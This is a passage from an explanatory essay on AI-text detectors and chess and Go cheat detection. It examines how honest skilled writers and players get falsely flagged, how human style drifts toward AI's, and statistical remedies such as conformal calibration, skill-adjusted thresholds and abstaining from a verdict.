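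A chatbot can also judge whether a text is AI-written, but accuracy varies widely between chatbots. In May 2026 a writer was accused of using AI for a story published in *Granta*. The magazine asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The writer was cleared of misconduct, and the story then won the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months too early, because the newest models now match specialised detectors. Gemini 4 Carbon made one error in 9,687 documents, which supports their view. But GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, flagged 47 percent of Karr and colleagues' abstracts from before 2016, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mislabelled about 14 percent of the human documents in Desai and colleagues' smaller sample. A teacher who pastes an essay into whichever chatbot is free may be using a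 far worse detector than the published results suggest.

### Edited and mixed texts

Many good writers revise heavily, and some now revise with AI. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of their 2013–2015 abstracts. Pangram, which had flagged none of the originals, flagged 64 percent of the new versions, and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. An AI did supply some of the wording, so these are not false positives in the usual sense. But the scholars had done the research and written the first version, and it would be wrong to treat them like someone who had a chatbot write the whole abstract.

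Karr and colleagues also found that more than 96 percent of the AI versions escaped both detectors after being run through a commercial humanizer. They concluded that people who use AI editing honestly risk punishment more than those who deliberately evade detection. The conclusion fits their data, but their prompt asked for a rewrite rather than a grammar check, and they used an older version of Pangram. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports the company's claim that Pangram 4 detects the AI component in 98.8 percent of humanized texts and can distinguish light polishing from text generated entirely by AI.

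Pangram flagged 27 percent of the theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but only 2 percent of the chemistry abstracts. It flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so more AI use in theology is a likelier explanation than a tendency to mistake theologians' prose for AI text. Human academic style may also have drifted towards AI's.

Researchers and companies use different thresholds for when edited text counts as AI-written. In one of the datasets Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edit changed a median of 2 percent of the words, and they counted the result as AI prose. Pangram 3.3 scores text from 0 to 1, counting scores up to 0.25 as human, scores of 0.75 or more as AI, and those in between as one of two grades of AI assistance.

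Professional writers may also be blamed for AI use by their editors. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain. Pangram Labs estimated that about 78 percent of the text was AI-generated. Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She says an editor made AI-assisted changes to the self-published version, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *WIRED*. If she is right, the detector may have correctly identified AI-generated wording, but her accusers were wrong to attribute it to her.

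### Two disputed novels

In September 2026 a pseudonymous account on X posted Pangram results that labelled *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, as 100 percent AI-generated. The novel had recently won the Prix du Roman Fnac. Orélien denied using AI to write it, Nwafor reports in *I didn't use AI to write my novel* (2026). The Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, removed the novel from its long list, according to *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software.

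Orélien says he drafted the novel in 2019. A reliably dated file from that year would be excellent evidence, because no chatbot of the time could have written it, though it wouldn't cover later revisions. In October his publisher confirmed that Orélien had stopped compiling evidence (Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026)). He also faces separate claims of plagiarism. Stopping leaves the case unresolved, but it isn't an admission, since trying to prove a negative can exhaust an honest person too.

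de Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*, argues that the exposure served a political project and not just literary integrity. An accuser's motive affects whose books get tested, and in chess that kind of selection can produce many false alarms. It matters less with a very accurate detector. Someone who scanned 1,000 honest prize-listed novels at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would have only about a 10 percent chance of flagging even one. Everything then depends on whether that rate holds for literary fiction in French, and most of the large published tests of novels and stories used English.

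In November 2026 the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, from submission after a British publisher's Pangram scan raised suspicions. Although Mertens had shown O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, O'Keefe wrote to colleagues that there was still a "significant question-mark" over the book. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals being unwound include a two-book deal in Germany, and that Mertens denies using AI and is taking legal advice.

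Schmidt, who shared the agent's letter on Substack, asked why Pangram had flagged the book if two other detectors had not. One possible answer is that other detectors miss more AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 study of news articles, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI. If a second detector misses about a fifth of AI texts and nearly always clears human ones, a clean result from it cuts the odds of AI use to about a fifth of what they were. That should count in Mertens's favour, but it can't outweigh a flag from a first detector with a tiny error rate.

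Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, points out that drafts don't rule out AI use, because a writer can use AI throughout revision. Keystroke logs have a similar gap because someone can retype a chatbot's text by hand. Even so, "little to nothing" seems too strong. Someone who generated a novel in a few sittings would have to fake a series of plausible drafts, while an honest novelist would often have them already. Drafts are stronger evidence if their dates are reliable and the author can explain particular changes.

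## Does learning from AI make honest work look machine-made?

Honest human work has become more like AI's in some respects. The change is clearest in Go, where professionals began to choose much better moves, as measured by an AI, soon after programs overtook them in 2016. In chess, the quality of play at a given rating hardly changed up to 2011, and in speech the known effect is limited to a small set of words. Detectors fitted to older work will therefore misjudge some honest people. The evidence that the most skilled people become more like AI first is much weaker.

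Suppose a student writes that a historian gives "a meticulous and intricate account". She may have absorbed those adjectives from a year of chatbot answers, she and the chatbot may both have learned the phrase from scholarly prose, or a chatbot may have written the sentence for her. Only the last could be misconduct, but the words are identical in all three cases, so no analysis of the sentence can reveal which is true. Researchers can sometimes separate these explanations for a whole population by using dates, experiments or settings where AI help is unlikely, while a detector analyzing a single essay has no such evidence.

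### Chess: better champions, stable ratings

Regan and colleagues found that the moves of the world's top players have improved steadily since the mid-1800s, so a fixed cutoff based on old champions would be too strict for modern ones. A skill-adjusted test instead requires that players with the same rating play equally well in different decades. Elo ratings don't guarantee this, because a whole group of players can improve together, for example by studying with engines, without their ratings rising.

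To check, they took games between players rated within 10 points of the same mark and computed Intrinsic Performance Ratings for three periods:

| Official rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |

Each figure is uncertain by roughly 40 to 60 points, and the figures don't rise consistently. A baseline from the late 1970s would have worked tolerably well thirty years later, except possibly for elite players. In tournaments with an average rating above 2650, errors at a given rating seem to have fallen somewhat after 1990, which would make an old baseline slightly unfair to those players. Computer study might explain this, but the data can't show whether it does.

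They also stop in 2011. Regan's current baseline uses games from 2010–2019, before Stockfish adopted a neural network during the pandemic. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that draws in classical chess settled at a higher level after that change. More draws might mean fewer mistakes, but the study has no data on who used an engine and cannot rule out other lasting changes from the pandemic. Human play was also changing long before engines. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning* (2012) reports that White's average advantage had grown over the previous 150 years.

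Opening preparation is a more immediate problem. The sixteen-year-old from the first example matched the engine on 228 of 400 moves, 28 more than expected. Suppose the count started at move 9, Regan's default for screening, and she had memorised the engine's line through move 14 in all nine games. She would match on all 54 of those moves (six per game) instead of the expected 27, which would account for 27 of her 28 extra matches. This slightly overstates the effect, because the baseline already includes other players' preparation. Regan notes that the range of moves counted can be adjusted, and for a well-prepared player it should be.

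*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) examined 403,010 games that about 52,000 people played against openly labelled bots on Lichess, and recorded whether each game was later analysed with the chess engine Stockfish. Players were about twice as likely to analyse a win as a loss, but stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. Engine feedback was associated with an accuracy gain of 0.037 points on a 100-point scale for the stronger half of players, compared with 0.021 for the weaker half.

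Once Riedl and Bogert corrected for motivation, the average benefit of the feedback itself was zero. Motivated players would apparently have improved just as much by other means. That correction is debatable, since it assumes that discovering the analysis feature does not reflect motivation. The cause hardly matters for a detector, because a motivated player improves past her old baseline either way. But the study followed each player for at most 50 games, so it provides little evidence about professionals who have worked with engines for a decade.

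Engine study also seems to make players more alike. In the 15 days after Lichess updates that involved the analysis feature, the variety of openings on the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations, whereas it rose by 0.19 after unrelated updates.

### Go: professionals learned more than the opening

The best evidence that experts learn from AI comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They took 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, and evaluated them with KataGo, a superhuman program. Their measure of quality is

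quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the human's move),

with win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's gives 49, the quality is 97.

Move quality was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points on average. Novel moves, the first in each game to create a sequence not found in earlier games, improved by 1.11 points. They had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary moves before 2016 and were about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

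Memorisation can't explain all of this improvement. About 40 percent of the human moves over the whole period matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line also improved. Moves 21 to 50 did as well, although 99 percent of games no longer follow any earlier game by move 21. Leaving out the opening, which helps in chess, would therefore not remove the drift in Go.

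The other explanations fit less well. Shin and colleagues did not test for cheating, but they tracked each player's median move, so a few cheats would hardly affect the results across the profession. Common sources are also unlikely to explain the jump, since AlphaGo's successors learned by playing themselves, not from human games. The study compares skilled players with their own earlier level, but its main results are averages, so they don't show whether the very best professionals changed first.

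As with an outdated chess rating, the error from a slightly outdated baseline adds up over many games. If honest study has raised a professional's true match rate from 40 percent to 45 percent, using the old baseline adds 5.6 to the z-score over 100 games with 30 counted moves each.

Later work complicates the dates. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "strategic tension", or how far the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would own each point, placed a random stone, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. The strength of the resulting network is the tension. (One author, Carlo Metta, is apparently the player whom an appeals panel cleared of cheating with Leela.)

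In major professional tournaments, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed high. Professionals are now close to neural engines on this measure. General improvement is an unlikely cause, because higher-ranked players have lower tension than lower-ranked ones. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were still weaker than professionals, so part of the change may have come from humans. If so, a detector that treated high tension as a sign of AI would penalise some professionals for a trend that began before any program could have usefully helped them.

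### Speech: picking up a chatbot's words

Written language is poor evidence of whether people are learning words from AI, since any text from after 2022 may contain AI-generated wording. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy" in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, so they compared 22 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts recorded before and after 2022. Twenty words that AI overuses became about 23 percent more common on average, while their synonyms rose by only 3 percent. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer.

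Many of these words were already becoming more popular, so Anderson and colleagues did not draw a conclusion about the cause. The same trend might have influenced both a language model's training text and its users.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, go further towards answering this. Their study now covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. To exclude scripts, they required at least two speakers taking turns and used a classifier to detect spontaneous speech from the audio, with about 90 percent accuracy. They compared each AI-favoured word with other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT appeared.

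Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found no such effect, which makes an existing trend a less likely explanation.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 3 percent had noticed anything about its vocabulary. An honest writer may therefore not know where a suspicious word came from.

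Together, the two parts make a good case that people learn words from AI, but neither measures how skilled the speakers are. The rise was largest in science and technology, somewhat smaller in education and business, and absent in sports. People in academic circles may therefore be more exposed, but these differences are between topics, not between good and bad speakers.

### Writing: mostly help, with some older trends

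Changes in writing are much larger, and direct AI use probably explains most of them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) puts the excess of AI-linked vocabulary in 2026 at 33 percentage points, compared with at most 2.9 in placebo tests. Lightly polishing its control texts with AI did not reproduce the pattern. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts added to PubMed in 2024. Such estimates infer AI use from surplus words, so they may also count a few authors who picked up the words but did not use AI.

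*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) separates style from subject matter by having a model paraphrase papers from before ChatGPT. The changes in wording show which words the model tends to use. This supports a link between language models and the recent shift in style, but an author who has learned to write like the model would use the same words.

The affected vocabulary is small. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) counts slightly over a thousand words, with the strongest effect in computer science and almost none in mathematics. Other features of academic prose have been changing for decades. Papers at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, became harder to read, with the average readability score falling from 37.7 in the 1980s and 1990s to 27.0 in 2020–2026. Much of that decline came before chatbots, according to *How Did Writing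 Change At CHI?* (2026). A detector trained on 1990s papers as examples of human prose could mistake this older trend for AI.

### How quickly a text baseline ages

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) measured how much harm such drift can do. They trained detectors on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested them on human abstracts from later years, all written before ChatGPT. One detector wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6 percent of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the AI-written share of a collection gave 2.3 percent for 2010 and 15.1 percent for 2020, when the true figure was close to zero.

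These were small detectors judging single sentences, so the error rates don't apply to the best commercial products. In a separate comparison on abstracts from 2023 and 2025, Pangram's estimate of AI use stayed close to that of a method designed to handle drift. Still, the small detector's false-positive rate rose by an average of 1.25 percentage points a year. One year of that increase would push a detector advertised at below 1 percent over its limit. Ren and colleagues did not report errors by writing quality, so nobody can tell from these results whether good writers were wrongly flagged more often.

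How often a baseline needs refitting depends on the field. Three decades of stable results suggest that most chess baselines age slowly, although elite play is worth rechecking now that neural engines are standard. A Go baseline from 2015 was badly out of date within a few years. The use of individual words can change even faster. In Yakura and colleagues' data, "delve" had fallen to 15 percent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts by early 2026, perhaps because speakers had learned to avoid it. Text detectors probably need testing on recent human writing at least once a year, and whenever a popular new model appears.

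### Refitting on contaminated data

Developers can no longer easily identify recent human writing. Karr and colleagues found that detectors flagged 9 to 15 percent of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows how many of those flags are errors, so a developer who wants to use the abstracts as new human examples must keep or discard the flagged ones without knowing who wrote them.

Keeping AI-written texts in the human reference set trains the detector to treat some AI writing as human. In the earlier example, people use a stylistic habit in 40 percent of sentences and AI uses it in 50 percent. If a third of the reference texts labeled human are AI-written, the measured human rate rises to 43.3 percent, and the difference shrinks by a third. Honest writers are then somewhat less likely to be wrongly flagged, but more AI text gets through. The bots and flagged accounts that Carlson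 had to remove from his chess data pose the same problem.

Discarding the flagged texts is more dangerous for unusual honest writers. Suppose a detector flags the most machine-like 1 percent of honest texts. Each year its developer collects new texts, removes the ones it flags, and resets the cutoff to flag 1 percent of the rest. Even if honest writing never changes, the detector will flag about 2 percent of it after the first refit and more than 10 percent after the tenth. The developer's tests will still show 1 percent every time, because the wrongly flagged texts have been removed from the reference data.

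Chess largely avoids this dilemma because supervised in-person games provide fresh data with very little cheating. Writing has no equally convenient source. Ren and colleagues note that developers may have to pay people to write while making sure they don't use AI, and that paid writing will differ from ordinary writing too. They also tested a method that needs no verified human examples because it learns from known AI text and an unlabelled mixture of current texts. It still recognised 89.8 percent of human sentences from 2020, almost the same as for those from 2010, but it was worse at detecting AI text.

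## How can a detector be built so that its errors do not fall on the best?

Suppose a university runs a detector on 10,000 essays, all written without AI. The false-positive rate is 4 percent for the 500 essays by its best writers and 0.2 percent for the other 9,500. The detector flags 20 essays by the best writers and 19 by everyone else. Its overall false-positive rate is only 0.39 percent, yet about half of the false flags fall on the 5 percent of essays by the best writers.

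Only error rates reported by skill would show whether a detector's errors fall on the best writers. In *BAID* (2025), a benchmark that compares detectors subgroup by subgroup, an AI rewrote human documents in the style of each author's subgroup, and detectors recognised the results about equally well for all subgroups. But finding out whose work detectors wrongly flag requires tests on human writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, proposes that universities run such tests before adopting a detector, using confirmed human texts sorted by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of task. Adding grades to that list would show whether the best students are at greater risk.

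If they are, there are several remedies, and most of them let more cheats through.

### Baselines with a margin of error

A skill-adjusted test usually treats a person's baseline as exact. An official can instead add the uncertainty about the baseline to the chance variation:

z = (matches − expected matches) / √(σ² + τ²),

where σ is the standard deviation from chance and τ is the standard deviation of the baseline itself. The sixteen-year-old from the first example matched the engine on 228 of 400 moves, against an expected 200, which gave a z-score of 2.8. Suppose her true strength is uncertain by 150 rating points. That is worth about 9.4 matches in 400 moves, and her z-score falls to 2.0.

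The margin matters even more over many games, because σ grows with the square root of the number of moves, while τ grows in direct proportion to the number of moves. Without the margin, a stale rating that is 200 points too low added 4.25 to a player's z-score by itself after 4,600 moves. The margin keeps that addition from ever exceeding 1.33, however many games officials examine.

The margin also helps cheats. A 2100 player who takes nine of every 30 moves from an engine typically has a z-score of 4.9 after 270 moves, and the margin lowers it to 3.9. The margin should therefore be wide for a teenager whose rating is out of date and narrow for a veteran whose rating has been stable for years.

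Writers have no ratings, but a text detector can at least correct for how predictable a passage should be, as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT do. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, measured the effect of this correction on pairs of formal and informal texts, all written by humans. The formal text looked more AI-like in 68 to 91 percent of pairs under three scores based on raw predictability, compared with 45 percent under Binoculars and 33 percent under Fast-DetectGPT.

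### Separate thresholds by skill

The university in the example could also set a higher threshold for its top writers. If detector scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, false-positive rates of 4 percent for top writers and 0.2 percent for the others mean that top writers' scores are on average 1.13 standard deviations closer to AI's. Raising the threshold for top writers by that amount would lower their rate to 0.2 percent.

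Suppose AI text scores 4.5 standard deviations above ordinary human writing on average. The original threshold catches 95 percent of it, and the raised one catches 69 percent. If the university protected its top writers by raising the threshold for everyone, it would catch only 69 percent of AI text. If it raised the threshold only for the top 5 percent of writers, it would still catch about 93 percent overall, assuming both groups cheat equally often.

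In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025) divided texts into 60 groups by length, formality, positive or negative tone, and a personality type that software inferred from the writing. An algorithm then adjusted each group's threshold for flagging a text as AI-generated. Averaged over nine detectors, the gap between the highest and lowest group false-positive rates fell from 95 percentage points to 43, while accuracy fell only from 63.8 to 63.4 percent.

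Those figures are less impressive than they sound. Half of the texts were AI-written, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, and a gap of 43 points is still very large. It is also unclear how much the groups contributed. In a version with 15 groups, every learned threshold lay between 0.970 and 0.998, while the two single thresholds they were compared with were 0.5 and 0.29. Some of the improvement may come from higher thresholds flagging fewer texts. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that GLTR, an older detector, flagged 99.3 percent of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05 percent at 0.95. A single threshold of about 0.98 would have been a fairer comparison.

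Jung and colleagues did not group writers by skill, which is harder to measure than text length. If the university judges skill from the disputed essay, a weak student who submits a chatbot's polished prose gets the lenient threshold meant for top writers. If it uses past grades, a student who has only recently begun to excel gets the strict one. Recent supervised work, where it exists, is a better guide than either.

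Even a sensible measure of skill will misplace many people. Isley and colleagues built an automated rating of admissions essays that correlated at 0.70 with the average rating by admissions officers, which is good for such a tool. If a measure correlates that well with true skill and both follow bell curves, only about four in ten of the writers it places in the top 5 percent belong there. This also means that only about four in ten of the real top 5 percent would get the protective threshold.

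### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from verified honest work and does not assume a bell curve. The developer runs the detector on m honest texts and keeps the scores. For a new text, she computes

p = (1 + number of honest texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

and flags the text if p is no larger than the false-positive rate she is willing to accept. With 999 honest essays and a limit of 1 percent, she flags a new essay only if at most nine of the 999 look as much like AI as it does.

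If the new essay is honest and comes from the same population as the 999, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 1 percent. A worse detector catches fewer AI texts but doesn't change that chance.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, introduced the method to AI-text detection, setting a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. They calibrated on 5,000 human texts from each of four datasets, and false-positive rates stayed within every limit they tried, down to 0.5 percent. At that limit, Binoculars caught 84 percent of AI texts in their own dataset, compared with 74 percent using a single threshold. In another dataset, grouping by length raised the share caught from 24 to 73 percent. Grouping can therefore improve detection as well as fairness, because a single threshold has to be strict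 enough for whichever group of human texts looks most like AI.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds in a similar way for a trained classifier. The classifier's false-positive rates stayed close to targets of 1, 5 and 10 percent in eight categories of text, and it caught nearly all AI text in most of them.

The guarantee holds only on average over the population that supplied the honest texts. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) demonstrates this with three detectors calibrated to a 5 percent false-positive limit at six lengths, from 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Over 300 random divisions of the data, the average false-positive rate was 4.9 to 5.0 percent for every detector and length. But at 50 tokens, one detector flagged 13.2 percent of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8 percent of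 human news.

The same thing can happen with skill. To protect its top writers, the invented university has to calibrate its detector using only their honest essays, and it needs enough of them to do so.

Calibrating a detector on someone else's honest texts instead of the writer's own is risky. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated on a single kind of writing, such as BBC news or scientific abstracts, false-positive rates on other kinds rose. Smirnov adjusted a detector to suit formal student essays, and the share of those essays it wrongly flagged fell from 68 to 42 percent. But under aggressive adjustment, the false-positive rate for another group of human writers could reach 80 percent.

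Smirnov concludes that such unfairness is built into AI-text detection, because predictability, the feature that helps a detector recognise text from unfamiliar AI models, also makes it flag formal human prose. Among 56 public detectors, those best at recognising unfamiliar models tended to flag formal human prose the most. That is good evidence about those detectors, but two leading commercial products flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 passages by well-known authors. The only remedy Smirnov found was training on formal texts labelled as human, and companies with huge collections of human writing may already do this.

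### How many honest samples it takes

A conformal threshold for a 1 percent limit requires at least 99 honest samples, and one for 0.1 percent requires at least 999. With the bare minimum, the real rate depends heavily on which samples the developer happened to get. Janga and Zhan simulated this for a 1 percent limit:

| Honest samples | Average false-positive rate | Range in 95% of calibrations |
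|---|---|---|
| 50 | No valid threshold | – |
| 100 | 0.93% | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 500 | 1.05% | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 1.03% | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 1.00% | 0.64% to 1.37% |

A university that calibrates on 100 top writers may thus promise 1 percent in good faith and deliver nearly 4.

Checking a finished detector takes even more. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent honest texts is (1 − f)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below f, that chance must be at most 5 percent. For small rates this means about 3/f texts without a single error:

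| Claim | Honest texts needed, with no errors | Time at 500 top essays a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 7 months |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 years |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 60 years |

One error raises the number of texts needed to support the 0.1 percent claim to about 4,740. Even a detector with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the rate the developer wants to claim, has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors on 2,995 texts.

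Collecting several texts from each person helps less than it seems, because a detector that flags one of a writer's essays is likely to flag her others. Suppose 300 top writers supply ten essays each, and errors on any two essays by the same writer have a correlation of 0.5. The 3,000 essays then carry about as much information as 545 independent ones, enough to support a claimed false-positive rate of 0.55 percent.

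Exceptional people are scarce by definition. In Carlson's Lichess data, the test games at ratings of 3000 or more came from only 105 verified humans. Dividing the data into finer groups makes the shortage worse. Jung and colleagues had about 19,000 training texts, half of them human, so their 60 groups averaged about 160 human texts each. Even if a detector wrongly flagged none of the 160, that would only support a claim that its false positive rate for the group is below about 2 percent.

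Universities could pool their samples. A statistician could also assume that the false-positive rate changes smoothly with skill and use good writers' results to estimate the rate for excellent ones. This estimate is least reliable for the very best writers, where it depends most on the assumption. Regan's chess model similarly relates a player's expected accuracy to rating.

### Where verified samples come from

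Supervised events give the best assurance that work is honest. Over-the-board chess constantly provides supervised games at the right level, with real prizes at stake. An exam hall guarantees authorship just as well, but students there write hurried first drafts. A threshold based on those drafts may flag an essay that one of those students spent a week revising at home.

Recording students as they write longer pieces would help. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes keystroke logs and video of the writing session as valuable context for a detector's result, and the same recordings could verify who wrote the calibration essays. But students who agree to be filmed may not be typical, and few people write their best while being recorded.

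Work that predates AI tools is an easier source of writing known to be human. A good example is the pre-ChatGPT applications in the study by Isley and colleagues, because the programme and most of the essay questions stayed the same throughout the study period. These essays are a much better sample than famous novels, which a detector's developers may have used in training.

Old work becomes less representative as honest style changes, though detectors differ in how much this affects them. Smirnov found that the rate at which formal writing was wrongly flagged hardly changed across 14 years of human texts, but the small detectors that Ren and colleagues tested became much less accurate within a decade. A developer could calibrate mostly on old work and check the result on a smaller supervised sample from the current year. Recent unsupervised work can't serve as that check, because nobody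 knows how much of it is honest.

Old archives also cover some kinds of skill far better than others. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 pairs of documents from a single academic editing service. These are plenty for measuring errors on edited research papers, but they are little help in estimating how often a detector would wrongly flag a gifted poet's work.

### Withholding a verdict

A detector can decline to give a verdict when good samples are missing or a text is too short to judge. Janga and Zhan propose a rule for short texts. At each length, the developer measures how much AI text the detector catches with its false-positive rate controlled. If even the highest plausible value is below a chosen minimum, the detector gives no verdict on any text of that length.

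A detector needs a minimum detection rate because a weak test's flags mean little. At 10 tokens, Binoculars caught about 10 percent of AI passages with a false-positive rate of about 5 percent, so a flag only doubled the odds that a passage came from AI. When the minimum was 80 percent, all three detectors abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. When it was 50 percent, only Binoculars at 200 tokens gave verdicts, and it caught 59 percent of AI text.

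Janga and Zhan also derive how much text a detector needs:

n = (1/ρ) × ((a × σ_h + b × σ_m) / gap)².

Here σ_h and σ_m are the standard deviations of the score per token for human and machine text, and the gap is the difference between their averages. The desired false-positive rate determines a (2.33 for 1 percent), the desired power determines b (0.84 for 80 percent), and ρ adjusts for dependence between neighbouring tokens. With a gap of 0.25, standard deviations of 1 and ρ of 0.54, the formula gives 298 tokens.

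The amount of text a detector needs is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the writer's style and AI's, so it needs four times as much text from a writer whose style is half as far away. The invented university's top writers are about three quarters as far from AI as the others, so the detector needs about 1.8 times as much text from them. If 500 words are enough to judge an ordinary student, the detector should abstain from judging a top writer's essay shorter than about 900 words. This works only with a baseline suited to top writers, because with the ordinary baseline a longer essay would make a false flag more likely.

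The same rule could apply when there is too little evidence about comparable writers. If a university has only 40 verified essays by writers of a student's standard, it has no valid 1 percent threshold for her, and "no verdict" is the accurate result. Staff must not read that result as a mild suspicion. These cases need other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation about the work, because students would soon learn which work the detector doesn't judge.

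### A second test on fresh work

Requiring two flags before anyone acts protects top writers much less if the detector tends to misjudge the same people each time. Suppose it has falsely flagged 20 top writers. If each top writer's essay had an independent 4 percent chance of a false flag, testing a second essay from each of the 20 would produce 0.8 further flags on average. But if the 20 came from a group of 25 writers whose style triggers the detector 80 percent of the time, about 16 would be flagged again, and the second flag would wrongly seem to confirm the first.

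If a student writes a new essay in front of an invigilator and the detector flags that one too, the second flag counts in her favour. She could not have used AI for the new essay, so the detector is reacting to her style, and the original flag becomes much weaker evidence that she used AI.

In chess, new supervised games can replace an outdated baseline. Suppose the sixteen-year-old plays another 400 moves under close watch and matches the engine on 220 of them. Compared with that record, her disputed 228 matches give a z-score of about 0.6. The new games are also useful because nobody picked them for being remarkable.

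A disappointing second result proves much less. Someone tested because of the best performance of her life will probably do worse next time, even if both performances are honest, and being under suspicion can make it harder to concentrate. Timed essays are also usually plainer than revised ones. A good second result is therefore much stronger evidence of honesty than a poor one is of cheating, and officials should weigh the results accordingly.

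### What protection costs

Protecting the strongest players from false accusations means catching fewer cheats among them, and strong players may need the least help. If a champion gets three of every 30 moves from an engine, her expected rate of matching the engine's moves rises from 61 to about 65 percent. Over 270 moves, that gives a typical z-score of 1.3, which falls further when officials add a margin for uncertainty in her baseline.

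Lowering the threshold for champions would expose honest ones to false accusations without catching many such cheats. Organisers of elite events can instead pay for searches, scans and delayed broadcasts, since they have only a few players to watch. A university can't search a student's bedroom, so it has to accept missing more cheats.

Garland shows how severe the loss could be by applying the theoretical limit on text detectors to the student whose writing most resembles AI's. If neither she nor anyone else may face a false-positive rate above α, then

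power ≤ α + δ,

where δ is the total variation distance between her writing and AI text. With a limit of 1 percent and a distance of 0.05, a detector could catch at most 6 percent of AI texts.

Garland chose the 0.05 as an illustration and did not measure it. A companion result suggests that such students are rare, at least for the best detectors. If a share s of writers lie within a distance d of AI, the overall false-positive rate must be at least s × (power − d). Given the error rates reported for Pangram 4, at most about 1 in 12,000 writers in the company's test data could lie within a distance of 0.5. A few extraordinary writers might still be that close to AI, but with separate thresholds, protecting them would at least not weaken the test for everyone else.

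### Equal error rates or equal meaning

Honest writers might want the same risk of a false flag whatever group they belong to, while a tribunal might want a flag to be equally likely to be correct whoever receives it. An imperfect detector generally cannot provide both kinds of fairness when some groups use AI more than others.

Suppose 1 percent of top writers and 10 percent of the others use AI, and the detector catches 80 percent of AI use and has a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent in both groups. About 98 percent of flags on the others would be correct, but only 80 percent of flags on top writers. To make flags equally reliable for both groups while still catching 80 percent of AI use, the university would have to cut the false-positive rate for top writers to 0.018 percent, an eleventh of the rate for everyone else. If top writers used AI more often than the others, equal reliability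 would allow them a higher false-positive rate.

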